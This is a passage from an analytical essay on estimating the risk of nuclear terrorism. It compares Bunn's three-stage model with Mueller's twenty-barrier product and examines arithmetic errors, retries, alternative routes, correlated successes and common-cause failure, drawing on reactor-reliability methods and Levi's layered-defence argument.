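Bunn's article gives much less evidence for the 0.4 than for the acquisition figures. It mainly cites a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, which concluded that a small group without access to secret documents could possibly make a crude bomb if it had the material. Bunn and a co-author discussed the difficulty at length in a companion article. This evidence doesn't establish a success rate, because a group that could possibly make a bomb might have a 4 percent chance of succeeding or a 40 percent chance.

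In his 2008 testimony, Bunn gave evidence for and against al-Qaeda's ability to build a nuclear bomb. American intelligence had judged that the group could make at least a crude device if it obtained the nuclear material. But the project would be the most technically demanding any terrorist group had ever completed, and some senior al-Qaeda members had shown confusion about basic nuclear facts. Bunn knew of no evidence that the group had assembled the necessary expertise.

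The final estimate is very sensitive to this number because the per-attempt probability is proportional to it. At 0.1 the ten-year risk is 8 percent, and at 0.01 it is 0.8 percent. Mueller cites Swiss physicists who thought a non-state group could hardly make a bomb. A reader who agreed with them would have to use a figure near 0.01 or lower, and could get a risk about thirty-five times lower than Bunn's while accepting everything he says about theft.

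The model also uses the same 0.4 for every route, although a complete weapon from a friendly government might need far less work than stolen material. This simplification barely changes the result: if every government transfer supplied a weapon that was certain to work, the per-attempt probability would rise only from 5.6 to 6.0 percent.

Bunn bases the 0.7 probability of delivery on the difficulty of finding a bomb once it has left a known site. Borders are long, legal traffic is enormous, and smugglers can choose routes without detectors. He compares border searches to a football team defending its own goal line, but one thousands of kilometres long. These are reasons to expect delivery to be easier than acquisition, but they don't justify 0.7 specifically. Even if delivery were certain, the ten-year risk would rise only to 39 percent.

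### The case with lower success rates

Bunn tests his estimate by halving the success rate of all four acquisition routes and halving the chance of making a working bomb. The chance of acquisition falls to 0.10 and the chance of construction to 0.2, while delivery stays at 0.7:

0.10 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014.

The per-attempt probability is a quarter of the original because two of the three stage probabilities have halved. With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual probability is 0.8 percent and the ten-year probability is 8 percent.

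Some analysts had advocated a figure of 1 percent over ten years. Bunn says that this would require cutting the same factors further, or assuming fewer attempts because groups judged their prospects to be poor. With six attempts in the decade, the formula gives 1 percent only if each has about a one in 600 chance of success. If each attempt kept the 1.4 percent chance of the halved case, the decade could include only about 0.7 attempts, whereas the known record suggests two to four for two groups.

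An analyst who accepts the 1 percent figure therefore has to think that attempts are very unlikely to succeed or that groups have almost stopped trying. Neither belief is unreasonable. As Bunn suggests, a group that learned how hard the task was might well give up, and then the difficulty would explain both a low chance of success and a low number of attempts.

Bunn did not try a fuller test, in which a computer repeatedly draws each input at random from a range and records how the result varies. He thought it would be of little use because nobody knows what the ranges should look like.

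### Comparing two policies

Bunn thinks that the model is useful mainly for comparing policies, and he works through two hypothetical ones. In the first, governments improve security at nuclear sites. The success rates of outsider and insider theft fall by half, to 0.1 and 0.15. The success rate on the black market falls by 40 percent, to 0.12, since better security prevents new thefts but does nothing about material that thieves already have. Groups also become less willing to try, so each makes 20 percent fewer attempts. The chance of acquisition becomes

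(0.2 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.12) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.111,

and the per-attempt probability is 0.111 × 0.28 = 0.031. With 0.48 attempts a year, the ten-year risk is 14 percent, as the article says. The drop in attempts accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without it, the risk would be 17 percent.

Bunn thinks the real improvement could be larger. Security levels within a country tend to cluster around what its rules require, but there are no binding global rules, so some countries fall far below others. A group can succeed only at sites where its abilities exceed the defences, so upgrading or emptying a few of the weakest sites could remove most of its opportunities. He warns that terrorists can operate more easily in some countries than in others, so the same site would need more protection in Pakistan than in Canada. He also warns that groups may respond to better security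 by becoming more capable.

The second policy, stronger counterterrorism, removes 20 percent of the groups, leaving an average of 1.6, and lowers the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent. Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 9.4 percent.

This result contains an error. To find the new per-attempt probability, the article multiplies 0.034 by 0.6. But 0.034 is the annual probability, which already reflects how many attempts the groups make. The calculation then applies the number of attempts again, and so counts it twice. The correct starting point is the per-attempt probability of 0.056:

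0.056 × 0.6 = 0.0336

1 − (1 − 0.0336)^0.48 = 0.016 a year

1 − (1 − 0.016)^10 = 0.15 over ten years.

Counterterrorism therefore cuts the risk roughly in half, to about 15 percent. The same passage also misprints the number of groups as 1 instead of the original 2, and the annual probability as 0.00472 instead of 0.0098. Neither misprint affects the 9.4 percent figure, which comes from mistakenly using 0.034.

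In the printed figures, counterterrorism looks clearly better than site security, because it leaves a risk of 9.4 percent rather than 14. The corrected figure for counterterrorism is 15 percent, which puts security slightly ahead. That small lead doesn't show that security is the better policy, because Bunn invented the size of both policies' effects and doesn't compare their costs. But a reader of the printed figures could wrongly conclude that the model supports spending on counterterrorism first.

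Bunn's main recommendation does not depend on the error. He argued for what he called a forward defence, which combines counterterrorism with a global effort to secure or remove the most vulnerable stockpiles. If both of his hypothetical policies worked and their effects multiplied, the ten-year risk would be about 7 percent, half the risk that would remain with either policy alone.

### The expected cost

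Bunn sets the cost of one terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion. Multiplying this by the unrounded ten-year probability gives an expected cost of $1.17 trillion per decade, or well over $100 billion a year. He does not discount future losses, because discounting over ten years would matter less than the uncertainty in the $4 trillion figure.

The $4 trillion figure covers the destruction itself and at least part of the wider economic and political damage. In 2008 Bunn estimated that a bomb somewhat smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima could cause roughly $1 trillion in direct economic damage in midtown Manhattan. Most of the $4 trillion would then have to come from effects elsewhere, which are much harder to estimate. Bunn cites Kofi Annan's warning, as UN Secretary-General, that an attack would push tens of millions of people into severe poverty. Counting only $1 trillion of damage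 would reduce the expected cost to about $290 billion per decade.

The model can also be used to estimate the value of preventing a single successful theft. A group that has the material has a 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 chance of carrying out an attack, so the expected loss is 0.28 × $4 trillion, or $1.12 trillion. This figure does not depend on how many groups exist or how often they try, so someone who doubts Bunn's view that thefts are likely can still use it if they accept his estimates for what happens after a theft.

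Bunn argues that action would be justified even if the probability were much lower. At 1 percent per decade, the expected cost is still $40 billion, or $4 billion a year. He told the Senate committee that nobody in their right mind would run a nuclear plant upwind of a major city if it had a 1 percent chance of blowing up within ten years. His argument supports spending something on prevention even at that level of risk, but how much to spend still depends on the probability. By his method, a programme that halved the risk would be worth about $2 billion a year at 1 percent per decade and nearly thirty times as much at 29 percent.

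### What Bunn claimed for the number

Bunn presents his inputs as "one plausible estimate" and invites readers who disagree to put in their own. He says at the start of the article that nobody can reliably calculate the risk. He also notes that the choice of model usually creates far more uncertainty than the choice of numbers, and that he does not try to assess the uncertainty from his model. Halving a success rate doesn't test whether four routes and three stages describe such a plot well, because it changes only the numbers.

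Bunn (2007) used the model again in his doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell*. The dissertation assesses what is known about each parameter and which policies could change it. It also adds a separate method for ranking individual sites and transport routes by their security, the threats they face and the material they hold. It identifies Russia, Pakistan and research reactors that use HEU as particular dangers.

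In his 2008 testimony, Bunn said that "nobody knows" how likely an attack was. He described his inputs as illustrative and said the real probability could well be higher or lower than 29 percent, a figure that by coincidence matched the result of a survey of security experts by Senator Richard Lugar's office. But he argued that if such estimates were even within a factor of three to five of the truth, the danger was large enough to affect the life expectancy of people living and working in midtown Manhattan or central Washington. At the low end, the risk would be about 6 to 10 percent over ten years. His halved case falls within that range, but the 1 percent estimate does not.

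Jeffrey Lewis, who had written about the cost of a terrorist bomb with Peter Zimmerman, called Bunn's calculation "detailed, plausible" in *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded. He criticized the physicist Richard Garwin, who had told Congress that the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20 percent a year, though it could be 10. Lewis pointed out that 20 percent a year comes to nearly 90 percent over ten years and 99 percent over twenty.

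Lewis said he would have put the probability an order of magnitude lower than Garwin did, because nuclear material is so hard to acquire. That would be about 2 percent a year, or 18 percent over ten years. It is a little over half of Bunn's annual estimate and within the range of 1.1 to 2.3 percent that Bunn's model gives when it counts only the known attempts.

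## Why do the two estimates differ so much?

Mueller's one in 3.5 billion is for a single attempt, so it should be compared with Bunn's per-attempt probability of 5.6 percent, not his annual risk. Bunn's figure is about 195 million times as high. Treating Mueller's odds as annual, as Downes and Hobbs do, would understate the gap, giving a factor of about 120 million.

The number of attempts cannot explain the gap either. The estimates differ almost entirely in the chance they give a single attempt of succeeding. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, Mueller's odds per attempt give an annual risk of one in 5.8 billion. At those odds, terrorists would have to make about 120 million attempts a year to match Bunn's annual risk.

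### The number of steps

Bunn's three stages multiply to 5.6 percent, the same as three equal chances of just over 38 percent. A typical stage is therefore about as hard as one of Mueller's twenty barriers, each of which has a one in three chance of being overcome. Applying Mueller's one in three to three steps gives 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which is not far below Bunn's result. Applying Bunn's 38 percent to twenty steps gives about one in 220 million.

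The factor of 195 million therefore has two parts. Going from three steps to twenty, at one in three each, multiplies the result by one third seventeen more times, which makes it 3^17, or about 129 million, times smaller. The remaining factor of 1.5 is the ratio of Bunn's 5.6 percent to Mueller's 3.7 percent for three steps.

| Number of steps | Result with a one-in-three chance at each | Chance needed at each for a result of 5.6 percent |
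|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 percent | 38 percent |
| 5 | 0.4 percent | 56 percent |
| 10 | 1 in 59,049 | 75 percent |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 87 percent |
| 40 | 1 in 12 billion billion | 93 percent |

Mueller cites two shorter calculations in support of his own. Michael Levi pointed out that a group facing ten barriers, with an 80 percent chance of passing each, would succeed only about 10 percent of the time. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst, assumed three barriers with a 50 percent chance at each and got 12.5 percent. Both results are roughly twice Bunn's. Mueller uses them to argue that a group staking nearly everything on one plot would find such odds discouraging. Discouraging odds are a reason to expect few attempts, but if either figure were the true chance of success, Bunn would be too optimistic about the danger.

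### Splitting a step

Splitting a step into smaller ones leaves the estimate unchanged only if their probabilities multiply to the probability of the original step. Mueller says his fifth barrier could be split into three. If the chance of passing the whole barrier is one in three, three equal pieces need a chance of about 69 percent each. If each piece is given one in three instead, the chance of passing the original barrier falls to one in 27 and the chance of the whole plot succeeding falls to one in 31 billion, even though the plot is no harder than before.

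In a note, Mueller matches Bunn's 30 percent for insider theft to his own barriers 1 to 5, the 40 percent for making a bomb to barriers 8 to 15, and the 70 percent for delivery to barriers 16 to 20. He leaves out barriers 6 and 7, which cover getting the material away. Bunn's 40 percent includes moving the material to the workshop, so those two belong with barriers 8 to 15.

| Part of the plot | Barriers | Result with one in three at each | Bunn's figure | Chance per barrier that gives Bunn's figure |
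|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider theft | 1–5 | 1 in 243 | 30 percent | 79 percent |
| Getting away and making the device | 6–15 | 1 in 59,049 | 40 percent | 91 percent |
| Delivery and detonation | 16–20 | 1 in 243 | 70 percent | 93 percent |

Mueller's list covers only theft with the help of insiders, so this comparison uses Bunn's figure for that route instead of his average over four routes. Bunn's figure for insider theft is an 8.4 percent chance of success per attempt, which widens the gap between the two estimates to a factor of about 290 million. The middle row of the table contributes the most to that gap, a factor of nearly 24,000.

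Mueller calls Bunn's numbers "wildly favorable to the terrorists" because they imply a chance of success of around 90 percent at most of the barriers. This challenge is reasonable because an analyst who estimates a 40 percent chance of making a bomb may have forgotten the relatives who wonder where a scientist has gone, or the neighbours who notice strangers. A long list of barriers helps reveal such omissions. If several of the barriers are hard, 40 percent is too high.

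But Mueller's numbers also have implications that are hard to accept. If 59,049 groups had each stolen enough good material for a bomb, a one-in-three chance at each barrier would leave only one with a working device. If 243 groups had a device ready to leave the workshop, 242 would fail to set it off at the target. A one-in-three chance sounds generous for a single barrier, but over ten barriers it amounts to one in 59,049, which sounds very harsh. Experiments discussed later have tested how people judge events split into steps like this.

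Some of the barriers also overlap. Barriers 8, 10, 13, 14 and 15 all require that nobody discovers the project, whether through equipment purchases, the team's absence from home, a careless remark, police work or local curiosity. If the chance of passing each barrier is one in three, the chance that the project stays secret is one in 243. If an analyst instead treated staying secret long enough as a single barrier with a one in three chance, the estimate for the whole plot would be one in 43 million.

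Mueller and Bunn disagree about how hard it would be to build a bomb in secret. Mueller expects the work to take months or more than a year, with skilled outsiders constantly coming and going. He concedes that Aum Shinrikyo ran a fairly large research facility, but notes that the police were not then searching the world for stolen bomb material. Bunn thinks the work could be small and hard to detect, and cites a 1977 government study that concluded a group could hire a modest machine shop without arousing suspicion. Evidence could narrow this disagreement, but counting the ways someone might discover a workshop does not show how likely discovery is.

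### Alternative routes

Steps that must all succeed lower the chance of success, but alternatives raise it. Bunn averages the success rates of his four acquisition routes because a group in his model picks one route per attempt. A group able to try all four would come away with nothing only if every route failed:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.43.

It would therefore acquire a weapon or material with probability 0.57 instead of 0.20. Its overall chance of success would be

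0.57 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.16,

which is nearly three times Bunn's 5.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that failing on one route doesn't change a group's chance of succeeding on the others. If a single weakness, such as having no competent buyer or organiser, would defeat a group on every route, then the three extra routes add little. In the extreme case, every group that could succeed on any route could also succeed through insider theft. The chance of acquisition would then be 0.3, the figure for that route alone, and the overall chance would be 8.4 percent.

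An estimate can also count the same tries twice. If a group tries the black market one year and a theft two years later, Bunn's model counts two attempts. Someone who combines them into one attempt with a higher chance of success must also lower the number of attempts per year.

Mueller's estimate rises far more if the group has alternatives at each barrier than if it has a second complete route. A second route, just as hard as the one he describes, would only double the odds to about one in 1.7 billion. But suppose the group had two independent ways past each barrier, each with a one-in-three chance of working. It would then pass a barrier with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and all twenty with probability (5/9)^20, or about one in 128,000, which is roughly 27,000 times Mueller's estimate.

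Mueller mentions one such choice himself under barrier 17, where the group can send the device through commercial freight or hire smugglers. But with only one device, a second method helps only if the group learns that the first is closed before committing the device to it.

### Retries

A chain of steps also can't represent a group that fails at a step and tries again. Downes and Hobbs object that event trees put terrorists' actions in a fixed order, although groups can reach their aims by less orderly paths and their plans often go wrong. They suggest trying state-transition models, which assign a probability to each move between possible situations. In such a model, a group that fails at a barrier can go back and try again.

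If a group has three independent tries at a barrier, each with a one-in-three chance of success, it is stopped only if all three tries fail. Its chance of getting past the barrier is therefore 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70 percent. Its chance of getting past all twenty barriers is (19/27)^20, or about one in 1,100, compared with one in 3.5 billion if it has only one try at each. With five tries at each of the twenty barriers and the same one-in-three chance per try, the overall chance rises to 5.9 percent, slightly more than Bunn's per-attempt figure.

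Some failures would expose the group, however. Let f be the fraction of failed tries that end the plot, and suppose that after any other failure the group simply tries again. On each try it succeeds with probability 1/3 and suffers a fatal failure with probability (2/3)f. The chance that success comes first is

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + (2/3)f) = 1/(1 + 2f).

| Share of failures that end the plot | Chance of getting past one barrier | Chance of getting past all twenty |
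|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Half | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million |
| A quarter | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| One in 13 | 87 percent | 5.7 percent |

The top row gives Mueller's estimate, and the bottom row comes close to Bunn's. An analyst who agrees with Mueller that each try at a barrier usually fails could therefore reach either estimate, depending on what they assume happens after a failure.

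The share of failures that are fatal to the plot must differ widely from barrier to barrier. A group that cannot find a poorly guarded store can keep looking, and it can replace a scientist who lacks the skills. The Los Alamos scientists whom Mueller cites described making a bomb as a long process of experiment and correction, so an early mistake need not be final. But if an insider goes to the police, or border guards find the device, the group is unlikely to get another chance.

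Suppose a group can try again after failing at seven barriers: finding a source, recruiting insiders, equipping the workshop, assembling the team, adapting the design, manufacture, and placing a team in the target country. With three tries at each of these and one at each of the other thirteen, the chance of success is about one in 19 million. Even unlimited tries at the seven would raise it only to one in 1.6 million, because the chance of passing the other thirteen is (1/3)^13. Retries can close most of the gap between the two estimates only if they are possible at most of the barriers, or if the chance of passing each barrier that allows no second try is much higher than one in three.

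The group's chances to retry also depend on timing. Before the theft, nobody is searching for the material, and a failed approach may do the group little harm. Once the authorities know material is missing, every week of work risks discovery. Mueller quotes Gary Milhollin, a weapons expert, who thought the authorities would probably discover the theft fairly soon and the whole world might then turn up at the workshop. If they don't notice the theft, the group has more time to correct its mistakes.

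Mueller also compares the plot to a lottery in which buyers must give up their life savings and their lives for a ticket. Few people would buy one, and a loser could not buy another. The comparison fits a plot that collapses after the theft, when the group may lose its money, material and members, but it is a poor fit for a failed search or an unsuitable recruit.

How much weight to give retries depends partly on what Mueller's one-in-three probability means. If it is the chance that a group eventually gets past a barrier, it already includes retries, and adding more would count them twice. But the wording of some barriers suggests a stricter test than eventual success. Barrier 12 requires that nothing significant goes wrong during manufacture, and barrier 13 that the team leaks nothing by accident. Bunn asks only whether the group ends up with a working device, which can happen even if many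 things go wrong along the way.

### Facts and structure

Most of the 195-million-fold difference comes from how the two calculations are structured. Mueller assigns a probability of one in three to every item on a long list and makes no separate allowance for alternative methods or repeated attempts. Bunn assigns a probability to each of three broad stages, and each probability already includes the group's chances of recovering from setbacks within that stage. The analysts would first have to agree on what each probability covers, because more information about terrorists would not settle how long the list should be.

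The factual disagreements between Mueller and Bunn are about how often a group with enough material would produce a working device, how soon anyone would notice the theft, whether a team could work for months without attracting attention, and how likely border checks are to stop a device. Mueller thinks each of these obstacles is much harder to overcome than Bunn does, and they would still disagree if both used the same three stages.

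Smaller factual questions can be easier to answer. The National Academies give the example of how likely a particular model of detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation. Engineers can measure that, but the result would settle only part of the dispute about delivery, because Bunn expects smugglers to choose routes without detectors.

Downes and Hobbs propose that groups of experts use the same model and look for the inputs on which they differ. In a three-stage model, a sceptic might put the chance of acquisition at 5 percent, construction at 1 percent and delivery at one in three, which gives a product of one in 6,000. These inputs are invented, but they are far below Bunn's, and the 1 percent reflects the doubts of the Swiss physicists whom Mueller cites.

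That estimate is more than 300 times lower than Bunn's per-attempt figure, a disagreement large enough to affect how much a government should spend. It is still about 580,000 times higher than Mueller's one in 3.5 billion. To reach Mueller's figure with three equally likely stages, the sceptic would have to give each a probability of about one in 1,500, including the stage in which a group with a finished device delivers and detonates it.

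## What if success at one step makes the next more likely?

Mueller and Bunn both give each step a single probability, whichever group is attempting it. Real groups differ, and whatever helps a group succeed at an early step may also help it at later ones. Ignoring this barely affects a model with three stages, but it can make a product of twenty probabilities millions of times too low.

### Why successes go together

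Money helps a group at several of Mueller's twenty barriers because it pays for insiders, smugglers, equipment and skilled workers. A safe haven helps at others because the group can set up a workshop and keep a team there for months with little fear that neighbours will expose them. Weak policing also makes it easier to move stolen material across the country. A government that tolerates the group can provide most of these advantages, and may also keep quiet about missing material.

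Each of these is a hidden common factor, an unobserved trait that raises or lowers the chance of success at many steps. An analyst may know that some groups have such a trait without knowing which ones.

Downes and Hobbs criticise event-tree models for treating very different groups as if they were alike. They point out that Aum Shinrikyo operated mostly in a rich country with its own security and intelligence services. Al-Qaeda worked across borders, sometimes in fragmented states without effective security forces and sometimes with a government's direct support.

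Help from people inside a weapons programme could get a group past many barriers at once. Kwok (2013) reports in *Evaluating the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism* that the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, in a review of *Atomic Obsession*, criticised Mueller for ignoring the possibility that disillusioned weapons scientists, or a rogue element within a state, might give terrorists access to a bomb.

### One capable group in a hundred

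Suppose that one group in a hundred is highly capable and has a 90 percent chance at each of twenty steps. The other ninety-nine have a 30 percent chance at each. Within either kind of group, the steps are independent. The average chance at each step is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.306.

An analyst who knows only this average, and raises it to the twentieth power, gets about 5 in 100 billion. The correct method is to calculate the chance of completing all twenty steps for each kind of group, and only then take the average:

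0.01 × 0.9^20 + 0.99 × 0.3^20 = 0.0012.

That is about one in 800, more than 20 million times the plain product. Almost all of it comes from the capable groups, 12 percent of which complete every step.

The plain product is wrong because each success is evidence about which kind of group is making the attempt. In an example with 100,000 groups, 1,000 are capable and have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, while the rest have a 30 percent chance. After five steps, about 590 capable groups and 241 ordinary ones remain, so the chance that a surviving group is capable has risen from 1 percent to 71 percent. A surviving group's chance of succeeding at the sixth step is 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.3, or about 73 percent.

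| Steps completed | Chance that the group is capable | Chance of success at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 31 percent |
| 1 | 3 percent | 32 percent |
| 3 | 21 percent | 43 percent |
| 5 | 71 percent | 73 percent |
| 7 | 96 percent | 87 percent |
| 10 | 99.8 percent | 90 percent |

Multiplying the re-estimated chances for all twenty steps gives one in 800 again, as the chain rule requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of multi-stage forecasts, discussed later, also relies on the need to re-estimate after each success.

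The error grows with the number of steps. Over three steps, the same mixture of groups has a 3.4 percent chance of success, while multiplying the step probabilities gives 2.9 percent, a difference most analysts would ignore.

The result also depends heavily on the invented inputs. If only one group in 10,000 is capable, the chance of completing all twenty steps falls to about one in 82,000. If one group in 100 is capable but has a 70 percent chance at each step instead of 90 percent, the chance falls to one in 125,000. Both results are still far above the plain product.

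The example also assumes that a capable group is good at everything. Michael Levi, one of the analysts Mueller relies on, doubts this. In an interview for The Phoenix's *Know nukes* (2007), he said that some groups may be very good at stealing material, others at building bombs and others at moving things around the world. *Book Launch*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave at the Washington research institute, reports that he criticized people who credit terrorists with almost superhuman skill. In his view, a group that gets HEU or plutonium will not necessarily master the science and engineering.

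Levi's objection makes a large difference to the estimate. If the capable groups have a 90 percent chance at only ten of the twenty steps and a 30 percent chance at the rest, the overall chance falls from one in 800 to about one in 49 million. Ordinary terrorism gives the objection some support. In June 2007, highly educated plotters built two car bombs in London but parked one of them illegally. The objection is weaker when a group's advantage is money or a government's protection, because these help with theft, construction and smuggling alike.

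### Common-cause failure in reactors

Reactor engineers faced the same problem with backup equipment. If a reactor has three pumps for one job, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a tiny chance of losing all three. But the pumps may share a design, a room and a maintenance crew, so one mistake could disable them all. *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, defines a common-cause failure as a single fault that makes several components fail. Its examples include vibration, contamination, wrong calibration and poor maintenance.

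Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor method in 1975. It assumes that a share β of a component's failures come from causes that disable all the similar components at once. The remaining share, 1 − β, affects that component alone. If each component fails with probability q, the chance that all n of them fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

If three pumps each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If β is 10 percent, common causes alone raise that chance to 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Adding a fourth pump would hardly help, because the common causes would disable it too. With ten pumps, a β of 1 percent raises the chance of losing them all from one in 100 billion billion to one in 10,000.

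In 1978, a group of outside reviewers set up by the NRC and chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether WASH-1400's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group gave three main reasons: a lack of data, questionable statistical methods, and the difficulty of putting numbers on common-cause failures. WASH-1400 had used conditional probabilities, but these were not enough because it could not measure all the ways in which failures were connected.

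Using a single β assumes that every common cause disables the whole set of components, so later methods also estimate the chance that a fault disables only some of them. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) describes such methods for engineers. Analysts of US reactors still mostly use two models from that period, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the alpha-factor model, uses the probability that a failure, if one occurs, involves two, three or more components.

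In an example from Ma and colleagues, a failure in a pair of motor-driven pumps has about a 1.1 percent chance overall of disabling both, but a 3.5 percent chance if the cause is environmental. They can estimate these chances because the NRC keeps a database of common-cause failures. The database has 164 events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they warn that the shortage of recent events is making the estimates harder to update. Analysts of nuclear terrorism have no comparable record.

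The beta-factor formula also applies to Mueller's list, with his barriers in place of the pumps. The terrorists succeed only if all twenty barriers fail, and each fails with probability one in three. Suppose one in a thousand of those failures has a cause that removes every barrier at once, such as a faction in a government that supplies the material and protects the plot. The chance of success is then about one in 3,000 instead of one in 3.5 billion. If only one in a million failures has such a cause, the chance is still one in three million.

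These figures exaggerate the effect, because few causes would remove all twenty barriers completely. But Mueller's product holds only if such causes are very rare. To add no more to the probability than his original one in 3.5 billion, they would have to account for less than about one in a billion of each barrier's failures.

### When success at one step makes another harder

Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. A larger team is more likely to have the skills to build a bomb, but it includes more people who might talk. In the table below, the figures for technical success are invented, and each member has a 3 percent chance of giving the plot away.

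| Team size | Technical success | Secrecy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 percent | 86 percent | 9 percent |
| 20 | 50 percent | 54 percent | 27 percent |
| 50 | 80 percent | 22 percent | 17 percent |

If a third of groups choose each size, the average chance of technical success is 47 percent and the average chance of secrecy is 54 percent. Multiplying these gives 25 percent, but only 18 percent of groups achieve both. An analyst who multiplied the largest team's chance of technical success by the smallest team's chance of secrecy would make a larger error and get 69 percent, far above the chance of achieving both for any team in the table.

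Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and good contacts among Russian weapons specialists, but it feared that bringing more experts into its biological programme would expose it. It kept the group small, and its anthrax attack failed.

Extra time creates a similar conflict. A team that spends another year on a bomb can correct more mistakes, but the police have another year to find the team. An analyst therefore has to estimate the chances of technical success and secrecy for the same team on the same schedule.

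A theft can also make every later step harder if someone notices it. Suppose three steps remain after a theft, and the group has an 80 percent chance of completing each one if nobody has noticed the theft, but only a 30 percent chance if the authorities are searching. The chance of completing all three is 51 percent if the theft goes unnoticed and just under 3 percent if the authorities notice it. If they notice half of all thefts, the overall chance is 27 percent.

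An analyst who ignores the alarm would estimate 51 percent, which is too high. One who first averages each step's chances gets 55 percent per step and 17 percent overall, which is too low. The alarm lowers the overall risk, but it makes the three later steps tend to succeed or fail together. An event tree needs a separate branch for whether anyone notices the theft in order to give the right answer.

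### Levi and the whole system of defence

Connections of this kind are central to *On Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi, 2007), which treats border security, policing, intelligence and the protection of nuclear material as parts of one defence. William Potter's review for the Arms Control Association, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, explains the book's premise that terrorists have to complete every stage of a plot, so the defence has to stop them at only one.

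Levi's main principle, which he calls "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", is that if something can go wrong for the terrorists, it might well do so. In his Wilson Center talk, he recalled that after the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Levi argued that nuclear terrorists, like Thatcher, would need to be lucky at every stage.

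He concluded that even modest defences are worth having. A group with an 80 percent chance at each of four stages has a 41 percent chance of completing all four. If defenders reduce its chance at each stage to 60 percent, the overall chance falls to 13 percent, although each defence stops fewer than half of the attempts that reach it.

Mueller used the same premise to argue that the danger is close to zero. Levi placed himself between "nuclear zealots", who think an attack is almost certain, and "nuclear atheists", who put the odds close to zero. He wanted to know which defences would keep the probability of an attack low.

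Judging each defence separately can give a misleading answer to that question. In the example of the three steps after a theft, suppose that better accounting lets the authorities notice 90 percent of thefts instead of half, but doesn't prevent any. The chance of completing the remaining steps falls from 27 percent to under 8 percent. But an analyst who looked only at the theft step would think the money was wasted, because the chance of theft is unchanged. Potter similarly notes that securing material at the source makes later defences more effective if terrorists still steal some.

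Real accounting may be far from that standard. Potter reports that Levi compared nuclear stocks with Fort Knox, where officials know exactly how much gold they have and rarely move it. Nobody has a reliable figure for the world's stock of HEU and plutonium, some countries have never made a physical inventory, and nuclear material often moves between sites. A theft from a poorly recorded stock might therefore raise no alarm.

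Levi also thinks defences can work by discouraging groups that fear failure. Several analysts have found that terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, tend to be cautious about tactics even when their members are willing to die. Levi therefore prefers stings in which the authorities pose as sellers, which make buyers less confident of success. He considered having governments buy up black-market material to price terrorists out, but saw that the extra demand might attract more thieves.

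Potter finds the case for an integrated defence convincing but underdeveloped. Levi asks governments to plan for threats less extreme than the worst case, but Potter complains that Levi doesn't define them. Levi also says little about the thousands of small tactical weapons in Russian and American arsenals, some of which lack electronic locks. Potter thinks these would probably be a terrorist group's first choice. He adds that Murphy's law applies to the US government too, because badly designed foreign policy could help terrorists grow stronger.

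Several layers of defence provide less protection if one weakness affects them all. A corrupt government might control the guards at a nuclear site, the police who would investigate a theft and the officers at the border. In a comment on Potter's review, the physicist Jonathan Katz agrees with Levi's main argument because nuclear plotters, unlike drug traffickers, have no spare suppliers or distributors. But he thinks the greatest danger is a group with links to a state that gets its material from that state's stockpile, through either a deniable transfer or a dissident faction. Such a group would avoid what Katz considers the hardest step for other terrorists, and the same patron could help it with the other steps.

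### Can Mueller's or Bunn's numbers be conditional?

Mueller could avoid the objection about independence by treating each one-in-three chance as conditional on clearing the earlier barriers. But by his numbers, only one group in 14 million clears the first fifteen. Such a group would very probably have exceptional skill, money or protection, yet he would still have to give it only a one-in-three chance of clearing the sixteenth.

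Using the same probability of success for every step could be correct if groups hardly differed and success were almost entirely luck. It could also be correct if the later barriers were harder by just enough to offset the greater average ability of the groups that reach them. In the worked example, nearly all the groups that have completed ten steps are capable, so their chance at each remaining step would have to drop from 90 percent to about 33 percent. The worldwide search that Mueller expects after a theft would make only some of the later barriers harder, and only if someone noticed the theft.

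Mueller raises his estimate a thousandfold, to one in 3.5 million, to allow for connections between barriers, but this covers very little variation among groups. Suppose most groups have a one-in-three chance at each barrier and a few have a 90 percent chance. If more than about one group in 420,000 is that capable, the overall chance of success exceeds one in 3.5 million. He offers no evidence that capable groups are so rare, and perhaps a dozen serious attempts are too few to observe such a proportion directly.

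Bunn's probabilities of 0.4 for building a bomb and 0.7 for delivering it are already conditional on success at the earlier steps. The 0.4 therefore has to apply to the groups that would get nuclear material, which may be more skilled than most but may also have spent much of their money getting it.

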